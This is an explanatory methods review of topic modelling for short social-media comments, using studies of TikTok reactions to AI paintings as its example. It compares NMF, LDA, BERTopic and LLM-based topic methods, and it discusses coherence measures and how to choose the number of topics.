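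Next come the topics. For "steal" in topic A, the top is 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 and the bottom is 2.008, so the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.66. The slight lean in the starting values grows with each round:

| Round | "steal" and "artist" in topic A | "pretty" and "colour" in topic A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
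| 4 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Topic B is the mirror image. After five rounds, comment 1 has weights of 1.05 and 0.03, and comment 5 has 0.96 on both topics. Further rounds bring the stray weights closer to zero.

Lee and Seung proved that neither update can raise the error. With W fixed, the error for one word is a bowl-shaped function F of that word's topic weights. At the current weights they construct a simpler bowl, G, which touches F there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The update jumps to the lowest point of G, so

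F(new) ≤ G(new) ≤ G(old) = F(old)

The first step holds because G is never below F, and the second because G is lowest at the new point. The topics do not interact in G, so the program can find the best value of each weight separately. The multiplication rule gives that value.

The proof that G never dips below F depends on the ban on negative numbers. Write h_a for a word's current weight in topic a and x_a for the proportion by which that weight changes. The gap between the bowls is then, apart from a constant factor, the sum over all pairs of topics a and b of

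(Σ_i W_ia W_ib) × h_a × h_b × (x_a − x_b)²

and none of these terms can be negative. The same argument works for W with H fixed. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, is a guide to the proofs for readers who want every step.

The updates never increase the error, but they can leave it higher than necessary. If both topics in the example start as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), they always receive identical updates, and the error stays at 4. If "steal" starts at zero in both topics, it stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Lee and Seung wrote that their rules always lead to a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. Gillis points out that such zeros can prevent this, and recommends replacing them with a small positive number when increasing them would reduce the error. Many programs now use faster methods,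 but most still alternate between updating W and H. No known method is guaranteed to find the best solution for every large table in a reasonable time, because the problem is NP-hard.

### What researchers have to choose

Researchers make several choices before the first update, and each can change the topics. Wang and colleagues report the number of topics, k, and how they chose it, but not their stop words, word weights, starting values or penalties.

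Researchers delete stop words because they seem to carry little meaning. The scikit-learn documentation advises care with the library's own English list, since a word that is useless for one task may matter for another. One TikTok user wrote "if it's made by AI it's not art". A list that removes "not" leaves "made", "AI" and "art", which could also come from a comment praising AI art.

A stop-word list can also remove clues about a topic. The words that Wang and colleagues grouped under "Perceived Theft of Art" include both "did" and "dirty". To do someone dirty is slang for treating them badly, and the viewer who complained that AI "did kyo n yuki dirty" was upset about how two characters looked. Some comments in the theft topic may therefore be about bad drawing. If "did" had been a stop word, "dirty" would look like a moral judgement on stealing.

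Researchers may want to delete words that are common only in their own corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did. In comments on videos about AI paintings, these could include "ai" and "art". They are the first two keywords of the topic "Rejection of AI Art", which could partly consist of comments that simply mention the video's subject. But deleting "ai" would also remove most of the content of "I hate ai soo much", so it makes sense to run the model with and without such words.

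A minimum word frequency removes rare words. A word that occurs in only one comment adds a column to the table but gives no information about which words occur together across comments. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) dropped every word that occurred in fewer than 20 documents. With short comments, the same rule can remove slang, names and creative spellings, and leave some comments with no words. Those comments have a row of zeros in V and belong to no topic, so researchers should report how many there are.

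Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the error. According to scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, the penalty can use the sum of the weights, the sum of their squares or a mixture. Penalising the sum pushes small weights to exactly zero, so each topic has fewer words and each comment has fewer topics. Too strong a penalty also removes real but less common complaints. The library's *NMF* reference page shows that it applies no penalty by default.

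### How starting values change the topics

The same table can have several equally good solutions. Gillis gives a small example, which translates into four comments that use only the words "stolen", "ugly" and "fake". Three of the comments each use a different pair of these words, and the fourth uses all three. With three topics, NMF can rebuild this table exactly either by making each word its own topic or by making each pair of words a topic, with the last comment containing half of each. A researcher could read the first solution as three separate complaints and the second as three combinations of complaints. Researchers often add a penalty that favours zeros to narrow the possibilities. The five comments about theft and looks have only one exact solution with two topics, apart from the order and scale of the topics, because each topic has comments that are purely about it and words that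 the other topic lacks.

In larger tables, the starting values determine which of many imperfect solutions the program reaches. Belford and colleagues ran NMF and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known alternative, 100 times each on ten collections of texts, with a different random start each time. On 11,527 *New York Times* articles, only 0.4% of the pairs of NMF runs matched on the main topic of every article.

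They also matched each topic in one run with its closest counterpart in another and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two topics' top ten words, where 1 means identical lists. The table shows the averages for three collections.

| Texts | LDA | NMF, random start | NMF, start from SVD | NMF, 100 models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
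| Internet newsgroup posts | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A value of 0.66 means that two matched lists share about eight of their ten words. The two words that differ can be enough to change a topic's name.

The third column of numbers uses NNDSVD, which calculates an SVD, splits each component into its positive and negative parts and uses the larger part as the starting topic. This removes most of the randomness. Some remains because the software estimates the SVD with a fast method that uses random numbers, and the remaining randomness mattered more in the noisier texts. The basic version also produces many zeros, which Lee and Seung's rules cannot change, so scikit-learn recommends a variant for those rules that fills the zeros with the table's average value. For the last column, Belford and colleagues ran NMF 100 times, leaving out a different tenth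 of the texts each time, then stacked the resulting topics into a new table and ran NMF on that.

Topics found in TikTok comments could well be less stable than those found in any of these texts. Each document in the tweet collection contained all of one account's posts from a week, so it had far more words than a comment. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) did find that topics in research papers stayed much the same across random starts, even with more than 25 topics, but scientists use a more regular vocabulary than TikTok commenters.

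Many researchers fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random values. This lets others repeat the run exactly, but it does not show whether another seed would have produced the same topics. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) raises a related problem in testing for differences between groups. The result of ordinary NMF depends on which local minimum the program reaches, so the method does not define a single value to test.

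A team can easily check whether topics are stable by running the model 20 times with different random starts and reporting which topics return. If "Perceived Theft of Art" appears in 19 runs and "Appalling Superiority" in six, readers have more reason to trust the first. A stable topic can still be a bad one, though, since a program that always starts from the same poor values will always give the same poor answer.

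### How latent Dirichlet allocation differs

LDA assumes a simple process by which people write, which nobody believes literally but which makes the calculations possible. Each topic is a list of probabilities for all words, so a theft topic might give "steal" 5% and "pretty" almost nothing. To write a comment, an imaginary author draws a random mixture of topics, say 70% theft and 30% looks, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for random sets of shares that add up to 100%. For each word, the author picks a topic at random according to the mixture, then draws a word from that topic's list. The software is given only the finished comments and works backwards to the topics and mixtures that would make them probable. NMF looks for two tables whose product is close to V, while LDA estimates probabilities, usually from the raw counts because its model draws whole words.

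LDA has trouble with short comments. Even if the software knew which topic each word came from, five words drawn from a 70/30 mixture would give an estimate of the theft topic's share with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 500 words. The result for a short comment therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about mixtures that the researcher sets beforehand. Suppose there are two topics, and these assumptions carry the same weight as 2.5 extra words from each. A comment with five words, all from the theft topic, is then estimated to be (5 + 2.5) / (5 + 5) = 75% about theft, while a text with 500 such words is estimated at 99.5%. Short comments also provide little evidence about which words belong together, since five words form only 10 pairs, compared with 124,750 for 500 words. Wang and colleagues chose NMF over LDA because their comments were short,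 but NMF has to learn its topics from the same few pairs.

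## Which topic model works best on short comments?

Two people can make the same complaint without sharing any words, as in the made-up comments "AI steals from artists" and "they ripped off painters for this". A model that learns from word counts can link them only through other comments, such as one that contains both "steals" and "painters", and short comments provide few such links. If each of the 19,071 "negative" TikTok comments has ten different words from a vocabulary of 5,000, together they contain about 860,000 word pairs. Since 12.5 million different pairs are possible, the average pair occurs 0.07 times, compared with 30 times if each text had 200 different words.

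Some remedies get more out of the word counts, while newer ones group comments by meaning or have an LLM propose the topics.

### Getting more out of word counts

The simplest remedy is pooling, which means joining comments into longer texts before running the model. Kaur and Wallace (2024), in *Moving Beyond LDA*, joined each Reddit post with all the comments below it. Pooling the TikTok comments by video would leave at most 207 texts for finding 14 topics. It would also mix opinions. If one viewer writes "gorgeous" and another writes "theft" about the same painting, the pooled text contains both words, and the model may put them in one topic although nobody holds both views. Pooling by author avoids this, but it helps little when most people write only one or two comments.

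The biterm topic model, which Xiaohui Yan and colleagues published in 2013, pools word pairs instead of comments. A biterm is any two words from the same comment. After "from" is removed, the comment "AI steals from artists" has three biterms: "AI" with "steals", "AI" with "artists", and "steals" with "artists". The model assumes that each pair comes from one topic and estimates a single mixture of topics for the whole corpus. It then infers each comment's topics from the topics of its pairs. LDA has to estimate a separate mixture for every comment, in this example from three words.

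Another remedy is to assume that each comment has only one topic, so that all its words count as evidence for that topic. Suppose a topic about theft and a topic about looks are equally common, and each of a comment's five words is twice as likely under the theft topic. The odds for theft are then 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The assumption suits "AI art is theft" but not a comment that mixes topics, such as "This looks so gorgeous! Shame it's AI Art tho".

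SeaNMF, a variant of NMF from 2018, adds a second table, S, with one row and one column for each word. Its cells record how much more often than chance two words occur near each other. The program looks for one set of topics, H, that rebuilds both tables:

error = Σ (V − WH)² + α × Σ (S − CH)²

V is the usual comment-by-word table, W gives the topics of each comment, C gives the topics of each word, and α sets how much weight goes to S, the table of which words occur near each other. If "steals" and "copies" tend to occur near the same other words, their columns in S are similar, so they get similar topic weights even if no comment contains both. The idea comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. But a small corpus gives a poor S because it has too few word pairs to fill the table.

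### How BERTopic works

BERTopic groups comments by meaning and only then looks at their words. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes the steps.

A pre-trained language model first turns each comment into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The model has learned from a large amount of other text that "ripped off" and "steals" mean similar things, so the two made-up comments about theft get similar numbers. This outside knowledge is the main advantage over word counts. Embeddings also help with misspellings such as "gorgeus", which a word table treats as unrelated to "gorgeous".

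When several hundred numbers represent each comment, the nearest comment is hardly closer than the farthest, which makes groups hard to find. BERTopic therefore uses a program called UMAP to reduce them to a few numbers per comment while keeping similar comments close together. Another program, HDBSCAN, then looks for crowded regions. It builds a tree in which large groups split into smaller ones as the distance allowed between members shrinks, and it removes branches smaller than a minimum size set by the researcher. Comments in sparse regions become outliers with no topic.

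Finally, BERTopic joins all the comments in a cluster into one text and gives each word a weight:

weight = count in the cluster × ln(1 + A / count in all clusters)

A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 5,000, and the theft cluster contains "ai" 400 times and "steal" 80 times. If "ai" occurs 10,000 times across all clusters and "steal" 100 times, their weights are 162 and 315, so "steal" ranks higher. The word list describes the cluster but does not define it, so a comment in the cluster may contain none of the listed words.

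The outlier group can be very large. In *Knowledge Discovery Based on Sentiment Analysis of Public Perceptions About Generative AI*, Maulizidan and Tania (2025) had 110,047 English tweets after cleaning. Their 12 BERTopic clusters contain 74,285 of them, so about a third seem to have no topic. In the 14-language Twitter study by Murayama and colleagues, the share was more than half. Removing outliers keeps junk out of the topics, but it changes the percentages. A complaint found in 5% of all comments makes up 7.5% of the clustered ones if a third are outliers. Researchers should report topic sizes as percentages of both all comments and clustered comments, and read some of the outliers, which may include real but unusual complaints.

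BERTopic also tends to split social-media posts into too many overlapping clusters. In *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2025) had an LLM pick the two most similar topics, merged them, wrote a new description and repeated this until a chosen number of topics remained. On all three sets of tweets they tested, this gave more varied topics than simply raising the minimum cluster size. Coherence often improved on Donald Trump's tweets and on tweets about Covid-19, but fell on tweets about cyberbullying. Llama 3 often refused to process the texts because they contained racist or sexual content. Angry comments about AI art could cause the same problem.

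BERTopic normally gives each comment at most one topic, so it can't assign separate topics to the praise and the regret in "This looks so gorgeous! Shame it's AI Art tho". Embeddings also tend to capture a text's subject better than its author's position on it, so "AI art is theft" and "AI art is not theft" could easily end up in the same cluster. This is another reason to measure stance separately.

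### Topics proposed by an LLM

An LLM can write topics as sentences, which spares researchers from guessing what a list of words means. *Prompting Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (2023) introduced one of the earliest such methods, PromptTopic. Pham, Hoyle and colleagues (2023), in *TopicGPT*, described another, which works as follows:

1. Researchers write two example topics, each with a short name and a one-sentence description.
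2. The LLM reads about 1,000 randomly chosen texts one at a time. For each text, it picks a topic from the list or adds a new one.
3. A program finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings, and the LLM merges those that mean the same. The program also drops topics that came up only a few times.
4. The LLM reads the other texts, assigns each one a topic from the list and quotes the words that support its choice.

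The quotations let a researcher check an assignment in seconds. Pham and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress that people had already sorted by subject. They scored how well the topics matched those categories, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Texts | TopicGPT | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Summaries of bills | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

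These texts are much longer than comments, which probably helped LDA beat BERTopic. The human categories were also subjects such as music and education, which may be easier to recognise than reasons for disliking a picture. Using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $100 per collection. A small open model, Mistral-7B, assigned topics fairly well but proposed 1,418 of them, too many to fit in one prompt. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

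The list of topics depends on arbitrary details, such as the order of the documents. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same bills in a different order, it generated 118 topics instead of 79. Dropping rare topics can also remove important ones. "Culture" was dropped because only 23 of 32,661 bills were about it.

A newer test gave worse results for the LLM. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy theory harms relationships, compared three models on 12,747 posts, with 50 topics per model. The LLM method followed PromptTopic and used GPT-4o mini. The study measured stability across three runs with the adjusted Rand index, which shows how well two runs agree on which pairs of posts belong together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

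| | BERTopic | LLM method | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability across runs | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Share of top words that are unique | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Assuming ten top words per topic, the LLM's 50 topics used only about 46 different words in total. Those topics were clearly poor, but the test used one small model and one procedure, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger LLM could do. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) reports from earlier research that no method is clearly best. People prefer the topics that LLMs write, but these methods are less stable and sometimes invent things.

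### Does NMF suit short texts?

Researchers often say that NMF works better than LDA on short texts, and Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing it. They say they compared both models with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which applies SVD to the word table, but they publish no scores. For support they cite *Are Deepfakes Concerning?* (Gamage, Ghasiya and colleagues, 2022), a study of 6,638 Reddit posts and 86,425 comments about deepfakes (convincing fake videos, images or recordings).

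That study does not test the claim. Gamage and colleagues list the same three models and say they used NMF because their texts were short, but they do not compare the models or cite a source for the choice. They ran NMF separately on the posts and comments of each year, which gave 115 topics, and could not make sense of at least seven of them. Their results do not show whether LDA would have done better or worse on the same texts.

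In 2019, Yong Chen and four co-authors found that NMF tended to do better than LDA on several public collections of short texts. In 2022, Roman Egger and Joanne Yu compared LDA, NMF, BERTopic and a similar model, Top2Vec, on tweets, and recommended both BERTopic and NMF.

Three later or larger comparisons give coherence scores for all three main models. Grootendorst used 44,253 tweets by Donald Trump. Maulizidan and Tania used their tweets about generative AI. Mutsaddi, Jamkhande and colleagues (2025), in *BERTopic for Topic Modeling of Hindi Short Texts*, used short Hindi product reviews and gave each model the number of topics at which it scored best. The table shows two measures of coherence, NPMI and C_V. NPMI runs from −1, for words that never occur together, to 1, with 0 meaning that words occur together as often as expected by chance. C_V normally runs from 0 to 1. The generative AI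 scores are averages over each model's 12 topics.

| Texts | Measure | LDA | NMF | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's tweets | NPMI | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Tweets about generative AI | NPMI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Tweets about generative AI | C_V | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Hindi reviews | NPMI | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.07 |
| Hindi reviews | C_V | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

NMF is level with LDA on the tweets, and on the Hindi reviews it does better by one measure and much worse by the other. BERTopic scores highest in every row. These results give only weak support to the claim that NMF works better than LDA on short texts, and no support for choosing NMF over BERTopic. However, Grootendorst developed BERTopic, so an independent test would count for more than Grootendorst's. Coherence is also an imperfect guide to whether people find a topic useful.

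The tweets about generative AI show why. BERTopic's two most coherent clusters consisted mostly of pieces of the set phrases "non-fungible token" and "Amazon Web Services". These words nearly always occur together, which guarantees a high score but reveals no opinion. BERTopic's largest cluster held 39,711 tweets, 36% of the total, and its top words included "art", "like", "people" and "artists". NMF had a separate topic with "artist", "work", "human", "steal" and "take". A researcher looking for complaints about theft would have noticed them in the NMF results but not in BERTopic's word lists. BERTopic might also have separated these complaints if Maulizidan and Tania had allowed clusters smaller than 1,060 tweets. They also tested Top2Vec, which scored only 0.33 on C_V, and LSA, but the published scores for LSA are identical to those for Top2Vec.

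Kaur and Wallace asked twelve researchers who analyse texts by reading them to compare LDA, NMF and BERTopic. Each chose a Reddit forum, such as r/nutrition or r/cybersecurity, and spent 10 to 20 minutes exploring the topics the models found in it. Eight ranked BERTopic first, three LDA and one NMF. One participant was impressed that BERTopic had grouped "horse", "dewormer", "apple" and "ivermectin", which pointed to a false belief that an apple-flavoured horse paste could cure Covid-19.

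If the 12 participants had chosen at random, BERTopic would have got eight or more first places about 2% of the time, so the preference is probably real. However, the published test statistic of 108 cannot be right, because the maximum for 12 people ranking three models is 24. The number of topics may have mattered as much as the method. BERTopic found an average of 67 topics per forum, and NMF found 15. NMF had only five topics for four of the forums, and one participant said that five was definitely not enough. Another found BERTopic's 131 topics overwhelming. NMF got only one first place, although it had the highest average coherence, at 0.68 compared with 0.65 for BERTopic and 0.50 for LDA.

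Kaur and Wallace pooled the comments into threads, so their results are weak evidence of how the models perform on single comments. The other tests used short texts, but tweets are longer than many comments. The average tweet in Janssens and colleagues' collections had 18 to 25 words. None of these comparisons includes texts as short as "ew ai", which contain little information even for an embedding to capture.

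### When each model makes sense

NMF still has practical advantages. In Kaur and Wallace's tests, it took two and a half minutes per forum on a laptop, compared with 13 minutes for BERTopic and 17 for LDA. It gives the same results each time it runs from the same starting point. It can also assign a comment to more than one topic, such as the one from the viewer who found a picture gorgeous but regretted that it was AI art. It discards almost no comments, so junk comments get a topic too. NMF is a good choice for a quick first look at comments in one language, or for a study in which many comments make more than one point.

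LDA suits long texts best, such as essays or pooled threads. For very short comments, the biterm model is a better choice if a team wants to rely on word counts alone. It needs no embedding model, so its results don't depend on how well such a model covers the language or slang.

BERTopic is the better starting point for a large corpus with slang, misspellings or several languages, if the embedding model covers them. Mutsaddi and colleagues tried five embedding models on the Hindi reviews, and a general multilingual one gave better results than two built for Indian languages, so testing more than one is worthwhile. BERTopic can also help track complaints over time. In *BERTilda*, Oliveira and Figueira (2026) ran it separately on overlapping seven-day windows of 357,896 tweets by members of the US Congress. They linked clusters in neighbouring windows if their meanings were similar and enough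 tweets from one also fitted the other. For some kinds of change, such as a topic disappearing, human readers confirmed up to 87% of the results.

An LLM is probably the best choice for a question like "Why do people dislike AI paintings?", because researchers can ask it for reasons instead of subjects. Wang and colleagues could have had an LLM read 1,000 random negative comments, propose a list of complaints and mark comments without one, such as "this is sick" used as praise. They would then edit the list and have the LLM assign every comment to one or more complaints. A complaint made in 0.5% of comments would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once among the 1,000, though a rule that drops rare topics could still remove it.

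Once the list is fixed, assigning complaints to comments is ordinary classification. Trained readers can label a random sample, and researchers can correct each complaint's share with the same methods they use for sentiment or stance. Labeling need not be expensive, even for a large corpus. If a complaint appears in 8% of comments, a random sample of 1,000 comments estimates its share to within about two percentage points. The estimate is somewhat less precise if many of the comments come from the same few videos.

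Researchers unsure which model to use can compare several on their own comments. *Exploring Public Converse on AI via Reddit* (Chen, Khoei and Singh, 2026) compared LDA, NMF and BERTopic on posts from AI-related forums. To test the models, researchers can have two people sort 300 random comments by complaint without seeing any model's output, then measure how closely each model's groups match the hand-sorted ones, as Pham and colleagues did with the Wikipedia articles.

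## How should the number of topics be chosen, and can the topic labels be trusted?

NMF and LDA return as many topics as the researcher requests. With k set to 5, NMF would merge different complaints about AI paintings, and with k set to 50 it would probably split one complaint into several. BERTopic determines the number itself, but researchers influence it through the minimum cluster size. The two approaches can produce very different numbers of topics from the same texts. Yüce and colleagues used LDA and settled on 18 topics for their Reddit texts about AI in education. When they ran BERTopic six times, requesting between 10 and 15 topics, it returned five topics in five runs and eleven in the other.

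Both results can be reasonable, since a broad subject such as cheating contains narrower ones such as false accusations. Researchers still have to pick a number of topics, and many pick the one with the highest coherence.

### Three coherence formulas

Coherence scores a topic by its top words, usually ten, which form 45 pairs. A program scores each pair based on how often its two words occur in the same text, then averages the scores.

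UMass, which David Mimno and four colleagues published in 2011, uses D, the number of comments that contain a word or a pair of words:

UMass = ln((D(w₁, w₂) + 1) / D(w₁))

Here w₁ is the word that ranks higher in the topic. The fraction is the share of comments with w₁ that also contain w₂, apart from the added 1, which prevents a logarithm of zero. Scores are normally negative, and those closer to zero are better.

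Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares the pair with what chance would produce. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe it as the standard measure for comparing topic models. With P for the share of texts that contain a word or a pair,

NPMI = ln(P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂))) / −ln P(w₁, w₂)

Suppose that among 10,000 comments, "art" occurs in 1,000, "theft" in 200, and both in 100. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect 20 comments to contain both, so they occur together five times as often as expected. NPMI is ln 5 / ln 100 = 1.61 / 4.61, or about 0.35.

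*Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (Röder, Both and Hinneburg, 2015) introduced C_v, which builds on NPMI. A program lists each top word's NPMI scores with all the top words, usually counting two words as occurring together if they appear within 110 words of each other. It combines these lists into one for the whole topic, then measures how similar each list is to the combined one. "Steal" and "copy" can therefore score well even if no comment contains both, as long as both tend to occur with "artist" and "theft".

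The choice of formula matters, as three made-up pairs of words from the same 10,000 comments show.

| Pair | Comments with each word | Comments with both | UMass | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "art" and "theft" | 1,000 and 200 | 100 | −2.29 | 0.35 |
| "ai" and "like" | 2,000 and 2,000 | 400 | −1.61 | 0.00 |
| "discount" and "canvas" | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

"Ai" and "like" occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, yet UMass ranks them above "art" and "theft" because "ai" and "like" are both common words. The last pair comes from an advertisement that somebody pasted under five videos, and it gets the highest possible NPMI. Set phrases such as "Amazon Web Services" raised BERTopic's scores in the same way.

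Short comments also make the scores noisy. If two words each occur in 50 of the 19,071 "negative" TikTok comments, the expected number of comments containing both by chance is 0.13. The pair's NPMI is −1 by convention if no comment contains both words, and 0.21 if one comment does. That one comment raises the average for a topic with 45 pairs by 0.027.

Researchers can count word pairs in the comments they collected or in a large outside collection such as Wikipedia. An outside collection gives steadier counts but rarely contains slang, so it is a poor guide to whether "slop" and "soulless" belong together. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers that introduced new topic models and found that three out of four did not clearly identify the texts used for the counts.

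### Why one topic can beat fourteen

The usual procedure is to run the model with many values of k, the number of topics, and choose the value with the highest average coherence across topics. On short comments, this can favour one or two topics that cover everything.

With k set to 1, the top words are the most common words in the corpus, such as "ai", "art" and "like". UMass gives common words good scores even when they are unrelated. NPMI scores them around zero, but narrower topics can easily score lower, because many pairs of rarer words never occur in the same short comment, and each of those pairs scores −1. If 30 of a topic's 45 word pairs score 0.2 and the other 15 never occur together, the topic averages −0.2. A researcher might still learn more from that topic than from a list of the most common words.

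Wang and colleagues ran NMF on the TikTok comments for each number of topics from 1 to 15 and calculated the average coherence, but they don't name the formula. They report the highest coherence at one topic in their method section and at two in their results section. They sensibly rejected the highest-scoring model as too broad to be useful, and chose 14 topics because coherence fell sharply at three and then rose gradually to a local peak at 14.

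The evidence for a coherence peak at 14 topics is thin, because 15 was the only larger number tested and a small dip there is enough to create a peak. Coherence had been rising for some time and might have kept rising at 20 or 30 topics. Wang and colleagues had already set aside the highest score, so their judgement of what was useful probably influenced the choice as much as coherence did.

The number of topics also affects which complaint looks most important. Wang and colleagues write that "Hyperrealistic Quality" (12.82%) and "Appalling Superiority" (6.50%) overlap slightly, and discuss them together. A model with fewer topics might have merged them into a single topic with a 19% share, by far the largest. Very similar complaints about skin colour also appear under different topics. "AI inconsistency when it comes to skin colour" illustrates "Failure to Meet Expectations", while a comment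 about darker skin colours illustrates "Scary and Disturbing".

The paper's "seven main reasons" are the seven largest of the 14 topics, with a combined share of 69%. The other seven make up the remaining 31%, about 4.5% each on average, and the paper does not describe them. Some may be junk, and others may be real complaints that fell just below the cutoff.

### A jump from 0.69 to 0.759

Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, studied 3,383 Reddit posts by people who described romantic relationships with AI companions. They used a version of BERTopic in which the researcher sets the number of topics, k. They first tried every fifth value from 10 to 50 and found the highest coherence, 0.69, at k = 30. They then tried the values from 28 to 32 and chose k = 29, which had a coherence of 0.759.

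Going from 30 topics to 29 should not change the average score much. If the 30 topics averaged 0.69, dropping the worst one, even if it scored zero, would raise the average to only 0.71 (30 × 0.69 / 29). The reported average was 0.759, so many of the other topics must have changed too. A different random start could have caused this, since the method uses random numbers both to simplify the embeddings and to form the clusters. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi do not report a random seed. If chance can move the score by 0.07, the difference between 29 and 30 topics means little, and a peak found on a single run could be luck.

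Yüce and colleagues tested how much coherence varies with LDA's random start. They reported a coherence of 0.528 for their 18 topics, then ran LDA again with five other random starts. The average over all six runs was 0.507 (standard deviation 0.010), so the published run was unusually good. The average for 15 topics was 0.493 (standard deviation 0.014). Eighteen topics still had the higher average, but the gap was no larger than a typical difference between two runs with the same number of topics.

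When scores are noisy, choosing the highest of many tends to select a run that scored well by chance. Researchers can avoid this by running the model perhaps 20 times for each number of topics and plotting the average scores with their spread. If several numbers of topics score about equally well, researchers can choose among them on other grounds.

### Do people find high-scoring topics clearer?

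Before coherence became popular, researchers judged topic models by how well the models predicted words in unseen texts. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether models that predict well also produce topics that people understand. They invented the word-intrusion test, in which people see a topic's top words mixed with one word from elsewhere and have to find the intruder. In the list "painting, painter, casualties, poems", for example, "casualties" is easy to spot. People tended to find the intruder less often in topics from models that predicted words better.

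Coherence did better. In 2014, Jey Han Lau and two colleagues found that it correlated with human scores, especially when they averaged over all of a model's topics. Röder and colleagues recombined the components of existing coherence measures and compared the new measures with published human ratings. Some, including C_v, matched the ratings better than the older measures did.

Hoyle and colleagues tested whether this still held for newer models. They fitted LDA and two neural topic models to *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics each. At least 15 people judged each topic tested, either by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale or by finding an intruder. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics but gave LDA's topics better ratings. The correlation between coherence and human scores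 for individual topics ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the coherence formula and the texts used for the word counts.

Four of the *New York Times* topics show how far the two can diverge.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
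| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI was high for specialised words that nearly always appear together, such as abbreviations from company earnings reports. The bedroom topic's low score on the intruder test is partly misleading, because its words are typical of property listings and someone who knew the newspaper well might have recognised them. People can therefore underrate a topic if they do not know the texts, so the judges for TikTok comments should be people who use TikTok.

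Hoyle and colleagues also tested how often coherence would mislead a researcher comparing two models. They drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 19% to 48% of the cases where coherence differed significantly between the sets, human scores did not. They discuss a study from the same year by Caitlin Doogan and Wray Buntine, which found that measures that work on one kind of text may not predict what people find interpretable in another. That is a serious concern for comments, since most of the human tests used newspaper or encyclopedia articles.

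In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six models, including LDA, NMF and BERTopic, to a specialised corpus of 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, with about 10, 25 and 50 topics each. Five philosophy students then tried to find the word that didn't belong in each of 330 lists. Top2Vec had the highest C_v coherence, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the students found the intruding word in its topics only 69% of the time, the lowest share of any model. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the highest share of intruding words found, at 90%.

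Prouteau and colleagues also found that coherence was higher with about 50 topics than with 10 for every model, but the students usually found intruders more easily when there were fewer topics. With BERTopic, they found every intruder at 10 topics and 82% at 54. LDA did not follow this pattern, and Prouteau and colleagues consider their sample too small to settle how k affects human judgement. Still, a researcher who chose k by maximising coherence alone could well have ended up with more topics than readers found clear.

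Coherence is still a reasonable first screen. It is quick to compute, anyone can repeat the calculation, and all the correlations Hoyle and colleagues measured were positive. Their strongest doubts concern neural models, while Wang and colleagues used NMF, an older method. A topic with a very low score is worth checking for junk, and a value of k that scores far below all the others is probably a bad choice, but the evidence does not support using coherence to choose between 13 topics and 14.

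### Other ways to choose k

When coherence scores barely change with the number of topics, researchers need other evidence to choose between them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, used LDA on 122,506 Reddit posts about AI from 80 communities, most of them for artists and designers. They tried 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 topics. C_v coherence was 0.61 for 20 topics and 0.62 for the rest, and NPMI coherence was 0.06 or 0.07 throughout. They read through the topics and chose 25 for the posts.

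Checking how stable the topics are across random starts can help narrow the choice. Yüce and colleagues found that matched word lists from different starts had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.34 for both 15 and 18 topics and 0.30 for 20, which means they shared only about half their words. They therefore advise readers to trust the general themes more than the exact word lists.

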